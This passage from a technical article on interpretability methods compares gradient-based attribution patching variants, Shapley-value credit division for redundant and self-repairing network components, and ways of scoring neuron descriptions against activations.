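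Σᵢ ∂F(xᵢ)/∂y · ( y(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ₋₁) )

where F is the network's output, y is the neuron's activation and the xᵢ are the steps along the path.

They then checked the scores against real interventions in a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each image, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on an all-black image, reset them all to those values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the mean absolute error was 457.9 for integrated gradients with ten steps, 458.5 with 100 steps and 457.3 for a single gradient. The errors were also nearly equal in the second layer (255.5, 255.7 and 255.3). Integrated gradients with ten steps took 564 seconds, and the single gradient took 14 seconds.

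Integrated gradients had no advantage in this test. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result because they avoided saturation, the problem the method is meant to solve, by measuring the output before the final softmax. Using ten times as many steps didn't help, so the remaining error can't have come from the numerical integration. Completeness guarantees the correct total only for the whole layer, so the estimate for a tenth of it can still be wrong.

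### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that have large effects but that attribution patching ranks far too low. They found two causes of these errors, and their revised method, AtP*, corrects for both.

One cause is saturated attention, as in the example above. A head computes its attention weights from vectors called queries and keys, and a change to one of these may have a large effect even where the gradient is almost zero. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the changed query or key, and uses gradients only from the attention weights onward. In the example, this recovers the full 0.498. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

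The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which were 0.05 and −0.04 nats in the earlier example. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 25%, the two cancel exactly, and the estimate is zero instead of 0.01 nats. A correction called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

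Suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one layer of a 12-layer model. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 0.05, and the other estimates are still zero. GradDrop divides the sum by 11, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero, so the result is 0.0045. This is less than half of the real effect, but it is large enough for the researcher to notice the component.

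#### Bounding what the estimates missed

These corrections don't guarantee that every large effect shows up, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical test:

1. Set aside the K components with the highest estimates.
2. Draw a random subset of the rest, ablate all its members together and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets that contain it. If effects simply add up, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the component's own effect.
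4. Use a one-sided t-test to find the smallest threshold θ such that the data rule out an effect of θ or more for every remaining component, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%.

Each run provides data on every component at once. With K = 1,024, the test took much less compute on a set of prompts than ablating each of the top 1,024 components on every prompt. Its weakness is that it assumes effects add up, so interactions between components bias the estimates. Under a simple model of interactions, this bias shrinks as the subsets get smaller.

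#### How well the rankings held up

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the components by each estimate, ablated them in that order to measure their real effects, and counted the runs needed to find the K largest. Attribution patching needed far fewer runs than the other approaches they tried, such as ablating components in blocks, and AtP* needed fewer still. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts than on matched prompts.

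This supports using gradients to decide which components to ablate. It is weaker support for using them directly as importance weights, because Kramár and colleagues compared ranks and gave no evidence on how close the estimated effect sizes are to the real ones. GradDrop in particular is designed to find important components, and its averages of absolute values aren't meant to be accurate effect sizes.

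Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for estimating neurons' average effects over many prompts. For attention components, they would add the correction for queries and keys. GradDrop helps mainly on single prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and matters less in an average. Kramár and colleagues are less confident in gradient-based estimates for whole layers, where replacing the activation is a bigger change and the response is less likely to be linear.

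### Relevance patching and neuron circuits

Relevance patching (RelP) tries to solve the saturation problem with a single backward pass. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant. SiLU, the activation function in Llama's neurons, is x · σ(x), where σ is the S-shaped function from the attention example. RelP holds σ(x) constant at its current value.

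If a neuron's input to this function is −4, the output is −0.072, so setting the input to zero removes −0.072. The ordinary gradient at this point is −0.053, and multiplying it by −4 gives +0.211, which has the wrong sign and about three times the correct magnitude. Holding σ(−4) = 0.018 constant instead gives −4 × 0.018 = −0.072, which is exact.

RelP also needs a rule for products, because Llama's MLP blocks multiply two signals computed from the same input. If the signals are 3 and 2, input times gradient counts their product twice, giving 12 instead of 6, so RelP halves the gradient. The scores then add up correctly, but they differ from what ablation would measure for a component that feeds only one of the signals, because removing either signal removes the whole product.

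RelP also holds attention weights constant, so a component that matters only because it changes where later heads attend gets a score of zero. Of the omissions these methods make, an exact check is most likely to expose this kind.

*RelP* (2025) compared its scores with the results of exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. Its scores matched those results better than attribution patching did, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

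Arora and colleagues apply RelP to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test is subject–verb agreement, for example whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". They score each neuron at each token on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, with the logit difference between the two verb forms as the output measure. They keep the k highest-scoring neurons as a "circuit" and evaluate it on 40 new pairs by two tests:

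- **Faithfulness:** with all other neurons at their mean activation, how much of the model's logit difference remains? The ideal is 1.
- **Completeness:** with the circuit's neurons at their mean and everything else intact, how much remains? The ideal is 0. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, even though it used ten backward passes instead of one. On a benchmark that uses much larger components (attention heads and MLP blocks), RelP did no better than ordinary attribution patching. Both had an average error of 0.08 across five tasks, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients.

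Both tests run on the original model, so RelP's approximations can't inflate the results. But because the tests ablate neurons in groups, they don't check each neuron's score. If a circuit of 200 neurons is faithful, the ranking put the right neurons near the top, but a neuron with twice the score of another may not have twice the effect.

Arora and colleagues also tested a few neurons more closely. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons, hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six clusters such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a cluster's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six clusters. In most of the dataset's 50 questions, rescaling a single neuron, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

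### Pruning before describing

Chen and colleagues use gradient estimates to decide which features deserve a description in the first place. Their features come from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. The dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B has 524,288 of them. Feature Attribution Patching scores a feature f at token t as

S(f, t) = Σₛ ( Δa · Wₛ ) · ∇ₛL

where Δa is the difference between the feature's activations on the normal and the corrupted prompt, Wₛ is the direction it adds at layer s, and ∇ₛL is the gradient of the output measure there. This is attribution patching summed over all the places where the feature contributes, and it needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt.

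The PIE pipeline keeps the K highest-scoring feature occurrences on each prompt, then has one language model describe the features and another score the descriptions. With K = 100, it kept about 4,400 different features across 2,000 IOI prompts. Describing and scoring them would cost $103 at an estimated $0.0235 per feature, compared with $12,321 for the whole dictionary.

To check the selection, Chen and colleagues ran the transcoder version of the model with only the kept features and measured the KL divergence from the original model's prediction. For Llama on IOI:

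| Features chosen by | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Attribution Patching | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching, one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 0.87 |

Random selection needed about 4,000 active features to match the gradient method's result at K = 100. A variant also tests how features near the cut-off interact with those already chosen. It reduced the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 at K = 50 but made no difference at K = 200.

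Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than the estimate from K = 100 upwards. Only about 255 features per prompt had any measurable effect when patched alone, so the exact ranking was random beyond that point. Chen and colleagues attribute this to other features compensating for the missing one. If they are right, Feature Attribution Patching is good at choosing a set of features, but many of its individual scores are wrong as estimates of single-feature effects. The success of the pruned set is not evidence that the scores are accurate weights for single ablations.

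Pruning also changes which features an average covers. On a task about Python documentation, raising K from 50 to 100 lowered the descriptions' mean clarity score from 0.73 to 0.63 in Llama and from 0.77 to 0.62 in Gemma 2 2B. Clarity measures how well examples written from a description activate the feature. The features with the largest estimated effects had clearer descriptions, so a mean over a small pruned set makes the network look better understood than it is. On IOI with K = 100, the kept features restored only 34% of Llama's logit difference.

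### Checking the estimates

Group tests are the most common check. Yamamoto and colleagues, for example, masked less than 1% of neurons in several models. Scores on cultural benchmarks fell by up to 30%, far more than with random neurons, while general language benchmarks hardly changed. Importance weights need a check on single components as well:

1. Fix the output measure, inputs, token positions and replacement value, and estimate the effects of all components under exactly those conditions. If the definition takes the absolute value after averaging, the estimate has to do the same.
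2. Ablate the K components with the highest estimates exactly, one at a time, and use the exact effects as their weights.
3. Draw a random sample of the remaining components and ablate these exactly too.
4. Report the rank correlation between estimated and exact effects separately for the top group and the random sample. A single figure for both would mostly reflect the difference between the groups.
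5. Report the largest exact effect in the sample, and the sample's mean effect multiplied by the number of remaining components. The product estimates the total weight outside the top group.

For Llama 3.1 8B, measuring a top group of 1,000 neurons and a sample of 500 on 1,000 texts would take 1.5 million runs, or 0.3% of the number needed for the full measurement.

The total in step 5 matters because small effects add up. Suppose the top 1,000 neurons have a combined effect of 3 nats, and the sampled neurons average 0.00001 nats. The other 457,752 neurons then have a combined effect of about 4.6 nats, which is 60% of the total weight. A weighted mean over the top group alone would leave out that 60%, even though no neuron outside the group looks important.

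Some of that total may be noise. If every neuron had zero real effect on the loss but was measured with a standard error of 0.00001 nats, the absolute values would average 0.000008 nats and add up to 3.7 nats over 457,752 neurons. Measuring on more inputs reduces this problem, and using KL divergence avoids it because KL divergence needs no absolute value.

A random sample is also likely to miss rare large effects. If none of the 500 sampled neurons has an effect above some threshold, the researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.6% of the rest do, but that could still be 2,700 neurons. The subset test by Kramár and colleagues helps here by putting an upper bound on the largest effect that the estimates could have missed.

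If the rank correlation in the random sample is close to zero, the individual estimates outside the top group are not useful as weights. The researcher can instead score the descriptions of the 500 sampled neurons, weight each score by the neuron's exact effect, and scale the result up to all 457,752 neurons outside the top group.

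## Dividing credit among components that overlap or compensate

Even when measured exactly, the effects of ablating components one at a time can be poor importance weights, because they may not add up to the effect of ablating the same components together. Each effect measures what a component contributes while the rest of the network is intact.

Suppose either of two components, E and F, is enough to support some behaviour. Removing either one alone doesn't change the loss, so each gets a weight of 0, even though removing both adds 1 nat. If the behaviour instead needs both components, removing either one adds 1 nat, so each gets a weight of 1 and the weights sum to 2. Removing both still adds only 1 nat, because removing one already eliminates the behaviour.

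Redundancy can badly distort a weighted score. In the three-neuron example, suppose a second neuron can completely replace C and has a description as poor as C's. Both neurons then get zero weight, and the weighted mean rises from 0.26 to 0.83 because only A and B still count. If C's 0.030 nats instead depended on two neurons that were both needed, the weighted mean would fall only slightly, to 0.23.

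The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is called the interaction. It is +1 when either component is enough and −1 when both are needed. Larger groups also have interactions that don't show up in any pair. If any one of three components is enough, removing one or two has no effect, but removing all three does.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For a network, it removes the components one after another, records how much damage each removal adds, and averages over all possible orders:

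φ(i) = average over orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the damage from removing the set S, and S contains the components that come before i in the order. With two components there are only two orders:

| Order | Either is enough: E, F | Both needed: E, F |
|---|---|---|
| E first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| F first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In both cases, each component gets 0.5 nats, and the shares sum to the joint effect of 1 nat. Each component gets its single effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. With these weights, the altered versions of the three-neuron example both return to 0.26.

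*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) justifies this rule, the Shapley value, as the only one with four properties. The shares add up to the total. A component that never makes a difference gets zero, and two components that are interchangeable in every combination get equal shares. If the output measure is the sum of two measures, each component's share is the sum of its shares under the two, so a researcher can compute shares separately for each input and average them later.

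Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for 17,216 filters in the image classifier Inception-v3. They removed a filter by replacing its output with its mean. Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The method found important filters, but this test doesn't show whether each filter's share of the credit is right.

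Coarser units make the calculation easier. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's effect among its queries, keys and values (the vectors whose content the head copies). Three parts have only eight combinations, so the calculation is exact. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimates the contributions of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B. Experts are alternative MLP blocks, and a routing network picks a few of them for each token. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on school maths problems by only 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert.

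### How networks compensate for ablations

Real language models behave much like the case where either component is enough. After an ablation, later components change their output in ways that offset the loss, an effect called self-repair. Researchers first observed it in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads took over part of the IOI task when the main heads were removed.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports compensation between layers in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. Typically, one later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes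 offset about 70% of the drop in that logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so no fixed correction factor would recover the importance that ablation misses.

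Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's running sum to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the sum, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. They checked one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The amplification occurred on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled activations, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. The choice of replacement therefore affects the compensation as well as the damage.

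#### Dormant backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much single ablations miss in the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small has three main heads that write the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

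Better estimates of single effects can't solve this problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. The difference appears only after another component is removed. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows.

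This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by single-ablation effects and 67% for the best gradient estimate on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%. So the method identifies backups for a particular set of components, which the researcher has to choose first.

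#### Counterweights

Some apparent backups may have been active all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four language models judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed these neurons' activations from their normal values to their values for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions.

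For 68 of the 81 directions, the contribution changed reliably in a straight line with the main neurons' signal. In 52 cases the line sloped the opposite way to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights because they oppose the main neurons in proportion to the signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Lines fitted to three settings predicted intermediate settings fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the tasks and components were different. The straight lines held only within the normal range of activations, and Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsity.

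A counterweight makes a main component look less important than it is. Suppose a main neuron adds 2 to the logit difference, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the main neuron lowers the logit difference by only 1, because the counterweight then stops subtracting 1. Removing the counterweight raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 1. The Shapley values are 1.5 for the main neuron and −0.5 for the counterweight. These values fit the two roles well, but a negative share causes the same trouble in a weighted mean as a negative change in loss.

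### Redundant inputs to attention

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. The softmax function turns a head's attention scores into attention weights that sum to 1, so lowering one token's score raises the weights of the other tokens. If those tokens carry the same information, the output hardly changes. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) shows that this compensation hides the importance of everything that contributed to the scores.

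The gradient of the output z with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ (gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ)

where sⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and gⱼ is the rate at which z changes with that weight. The bracket compares one token with the weighted average of all of them. If every token with a substantial weight has the same g, the bracket is close to zero and so is the gradient. The exact softmax correction in AtP* doesn't help here, because the exact effect of changing one score really is small.

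GIM changes only the backward pass. It makes three modifications:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by 2 first. This spreads the attention weights over more tokens, so the terms in the bracket are less likely to cancel.
- It holds the layer-normalisation factor constant, which removes the compensation from rescaling.
- It divides the gradient by the number of inputs wherever the network multiplies signals together, as RelP does for MLP blocks.

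Consider three tokens with attention scores of 6, 6 and 0, where the first two carry a value of 1 and the third carries 0. The head's output is 0.999. Setting both high scores to 0 lowers it by 0.332. The methods give the two scores the following credit:

| Method | Credit for each score | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary gradient × change | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 × change | 0.036 | 0.071 |
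| Shapley value | 0.166 | 0.332 |

The higher temperature increases the estimate almost tenfold, but the estimate is still only about a fifth of the joint effect. The method does not ensure that the credits add up to the right total. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 because it worked well for one model on two datasets.

They tested GIM on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using six datasets. Ablating the two largest attention scores together generally had a bigger effect than the sum of ablating each alone, so this form of redundancy is common. To evaluate the attributions, they removed input tokens in order of estimated importance and measured the average drop in the output. For Llama 3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, the drop was 0.62 with GIM, 0.60 with AttnLRP (the strongest earlier method), 0.39 with ordinary gradients and 0.28 with integrated gradients.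 GIM scored best in most combinations of model and dataset. In the smaller Qwen model, the temperature change sometimes made the results worse.

The results for internal components were less clear. In Llama 3.2 1B, GIM was best in the early layers, but integrated gradients were slightly better in the middle and late ones. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that the temperature change affects the gradients in several ways, so they can't be sure that correcting for redundancy caused the improvement. GIM is a reasonable way to find components that single ablations overlook, but there is much less evidence for using its scores directly as importance weights.

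### Splitting one feature into several

A researcher can create redundancy without changing the network. Training a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary may turn one feature into several near-duplicates that are active together and share the original feature's effect.

Suppose ablating feature C produces a KL divergence of 0.030 nats, and a new dictionary replaces C with five equal copies. Each copy shifts the logits by a fifth as much. KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so ablating one copy produces a twenty-fifth of the original divergence, or 0.0012 nats, and the five weights sum to only 0.006. If A and B keep their weights and every copy has the same poor description as C, the weighted mean rises from 0.26 to 0.41, even though the network and the quality of the descriptions have not changed.

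If a feature splits into several that are active at different tokens, for instance with each covering a different kind of text, their average effects add up to roughly the original feature's. If it splits into copies and later layers need only one of them, each copy's individual effect can fall to zero.

Shapley values handle the five equal copies correctly, giving each 0.006 nats and 0.030 in total. However, they also depend on the choice of units. Suppose again that either E or F is enough, so each has a share of 0.5. Splitting E into two parts can change the total share for E:

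| Units | Share for E's parts | Share for F |
|---|---|---|
| E whole | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E split into two parts, either of which is enough | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| E split into two parts, both of which are needed | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The behaviour is the same in every row, so a difference in weighted scores between two dictionaries can reflect how each one divides up the network as well as how good its descriptions are.

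### Costs and assumptions of the remedies

The table compares the main options for n components. Each run means one run of the network on one input.

| Method | Runs per input | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | n | Effects add up |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | Every combination of removals is a meaningful test |
| Sampled Shapley values | n per order sampled | The same, and the sample contains enough orders |
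| Random subsets | 1 per subset, with data on all components | Interactions are small, or the removal rate is appropriate |
| Conditional co-ablation | About 2n | The researcher knows which set to remove first |
| Cluster ablation | 1 per cluster | Components overlap only within clusters |

Ghorbani and Zou's basic sampling method took around 100,000 samples per filter in a small image classifier. An adaptive version, which concentrated on filters near the boundary of the top 100, needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. At 10,000 samples per neuron, the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would need about 4.6 billion runs, even with one text per sample. Ablating every neuron separately on 1,000 texts would take a tenth as many.

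Sampling also uses much of its computation on networks that barely work, because a random order removes, on average, half of the other components before a given one. Ghorbani and Zou save runs by counting all further effects as zero once performance falls below a threshold. A component's share still depends partly on how it behaves in a badly damaged network, which may have little to do with its normal role.

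Ablating random subsets of components gives more control over the amount of damage. In the test by Kramár and colleagues, each component is independently included in the ablated subset with probability p. If either E or F is enough, the estimated effect of E is p, because removing E matters only when F is also removed. If both are needed, the estimate is 1 − p, because removing E matters only when F is intact. A small p therefore gives nearly the same answer as single ablation, while p = 0.5 gives 0.5 in both cases. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value for any number of components. Kramár and colleagues count interactions as bias, but dividing credit requires including these interactions, which single ablation misses.

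Cluster weights are the most practical option for a large model. The researcher groups components that seem to do the same job, ablates each group together, and uses the joint effect as the group's weight. When C has a replacement in the three-neuron example, ablating C and its replacement together has an effect of 0.030 nats, and the weighted mean is again 0.26. Within a group, the researcher can divide the weight equally or use Shapley values, which are easy to compute for a handful of components.

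Finding the groups is harder, because testing every pair among 1,000 neurons takes 499,500 runs per text, more than ablating each of Llama's neurons once. Redundancy makes single effects small, so a search among the neurons with the largest single effects will tend to miss it. Components with similar activations or output directions are better candidates. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the network's parameters alone give some indication of which components interact. The alignment between one component's output direction and the directions a later component responds to had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the strength of their coupling.

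Ablating several components together may insert replacement values that contradict one another, which makes the joint effect larger than the sum of their individual effects even when the components don't overlap. Li and Janson found that spoofing accounts for most of the damage in whole circuits too. Repeating the test with another replacement value helps to distinguish contradictory values from overlap. The same precaution applies when a researcher replaces many components with predictions from their descriptions.

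### Why the network doesn't settle the division

Ablations can measure the damage from removing each combination of components, but they can't determine how to divide that damage among the individual components. Ghorbani and Zou note that there are many ways to divide a network's performance among its parts. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a particular set of properties, but not everyone has to accept those properties. For example, the requirement that interchangeable components get equal credit could be disputed.

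Edin and colleagues use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. Both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would still die if one of them had not fired. But they argue that a component should get no credit for the normal output if it starts contributing only after another component is removed. Similarly, if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the shooting in Sarajevo and later died of cancer, we would not say that both the shooting and the cancer had killed him.

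If removing either E or F alone leaves the loss unchanged but removing both raises it by 1 nat, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 nats. Shapley values therefore can't show whether both components normally contribute or only E does and F is a dormant backup. Removing E while holding F at its normal activation distinguishes the two cases. The loss rises by 1 nat if F is dormant and stays the same if F is already doing the job. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on their backup heads, and the logit difference fell sharply when the heads couldn't respond to the removal.

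Even then, someone has to decide whether a backup should count. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates. The answer depends on what the score is for. Suppose E's description scores 0.9 and the dormant F's scores 0.1. Crediting only E gives a weighted mean of 0.9, which measures how well people understand the network's normal operation. Crediting both equally gives 0.5, which is more relevant to someone who plans to remove E and needs to know what the network will do afterward.

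## Scoring a description against activations

Most studies use an activation score as the sₖ in the weighted mean.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three activation scores are common. In each, a language model judge receives the description and some texts, but not the component's real activations.

Simulation is OpenAI's original method. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations p and the real activations a, pooled over all tokens of all test texts:

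r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (pₜ − p̄)² )

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two simpler tests. A sparse feature is inactive almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activation is between "on" and "off", and a yes-or-no question captures most of what there is to predict. In detection, the judge gets five texts at a time, some of which activate the feature, and answers which of them fit the description. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text carry marks, and the judge answers whether every marked token fits the description. The marks are on active tokens in some texts and on wrong tokens in others. For both tests, the score is

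½ × (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)

so guessing gives 0.5.

The costs below are for 100 test texts per feature, at the prices the paper used:

| Score | Tokens read per feature | Tokens written | 100,000 features, Llama 70B | 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
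| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

One-pass simulation needs the judge's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt. The providers of the best closed models don't release these, so researchers using those models have to simulate token by token, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

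The three scores can differ for the same description. The description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, because nearly every text contains such verbs. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise a marked address but could not predict which part of it would activate the feature.

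Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Since detection and fuzzing take little compute and fail in different ways, it makes sense to run both. Neither measures the component's effect on the output, as intervention scoring does.

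### Choosing the test inputs

Testing only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly favours narrow descriptions. One feature was active on "buffer" in the sense of something that separates or protects, but also on "buff" and on the name "Buffy". An explainer shown only the top examples described only the first use. To avoid this, researchers usually divide the active examples into ten equal groups by strength of activation and test on ten examples from each. On this kind of test, the narrow description scored 0.74 for detection, and a broader one that mentioned all the uses scored 0.93.

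Giving the explainer examples from the whole range of activations can make its description worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the wider sample led to a vague description that scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the one written from top examples. The researcher can generate descriptions both ways and keep the better one, as long as the test covers the whole range.

#### How much of the effect the top inputs carry

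The zero-ablation experiment in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, shows how little of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations. In 2024, they tested the neurons (here, channels) of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation set. The impact of neuron k on image x is

Iₖ(x) = ½ × (accuracy lost + loss added)

with each term expressed as a fraction of the model's total over the whole dataset. Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total impact that falls on the fraction β of images that activate it most:

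TIₖ(β) = Σ |Iₖ(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |Iₖ(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The averages over all neurons were:

| Share of images, by activation | Share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% had about eight times the average effect, but these images were so few that they contributed little to the total. Popular methods at the time described neurons from their top 15 or 100 images. The effect was more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer.

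These figures probably depend on the replacement value. Setting a usually active neuron to zero can do damage on ordinary images too. Setting it to its mean would have almost no effect on images where its activation is already near the mean, so the top images would probably account for a larger share of the total effect. The figures also don't apply to sparse features. If a feature is active on 1% of texts, setting it to zero changes nothing on the other 99%, so the top 1% account for the whole effect.

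A neuron's weaker activations can represent something quite different from its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The description "snow" would therefore get a perfect score on a test that used only the neuron's top images, even though it leaves out the animals.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

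Testing only active inputs also can't catch a description that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the first three. Recall is the share of active inputs that fit the description. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the neuron is active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that are active and fit the description, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

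| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet" and "dog" have the same precision, so only IoU identifies "pet" as the right description. In many studies of image models, raters judge whether the images that most activate a neuron fit a description, which measures recall.

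Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scoring formula. Both start from the correct concept for a neuron, recorded as a list of the inputs where it is present:

- **Missing Labels:** delete half of the labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow.
- **Extra Labels:** add random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the concept too broad.

In both cases, the score should fall. A fall counted if the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, dropped by more than 0.001. A formula passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated ones.

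They also took neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and scored them against right and wrong concepts. In the last column below, 1 means every right pairing scored higher than every wrong one.

| Formula | Score fell, Missing Labels | Score fell, Extra Labels | Passes | Separates right from wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes | 0.88 |
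| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes | 0.87 |
| Area under precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | no | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no | 0.66 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 64% | 49% | no | 0.09 |

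F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. AUC is the probability that a random active input gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one. The percentages are for real neurons. Cosine similarity passes, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

The formulas differ less clearly in the last column, where precision does nearly as well as F1. A formula must at least pass the label tests, but passing them doesn't show that it is good.

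#### Why common versions fail

The failures occur mostly with rare concepts. If a concept is present on more than 10% of inputs, every formula except recall detects the extra labels. The rarer the concept, the less the extra labels change the failing scores.

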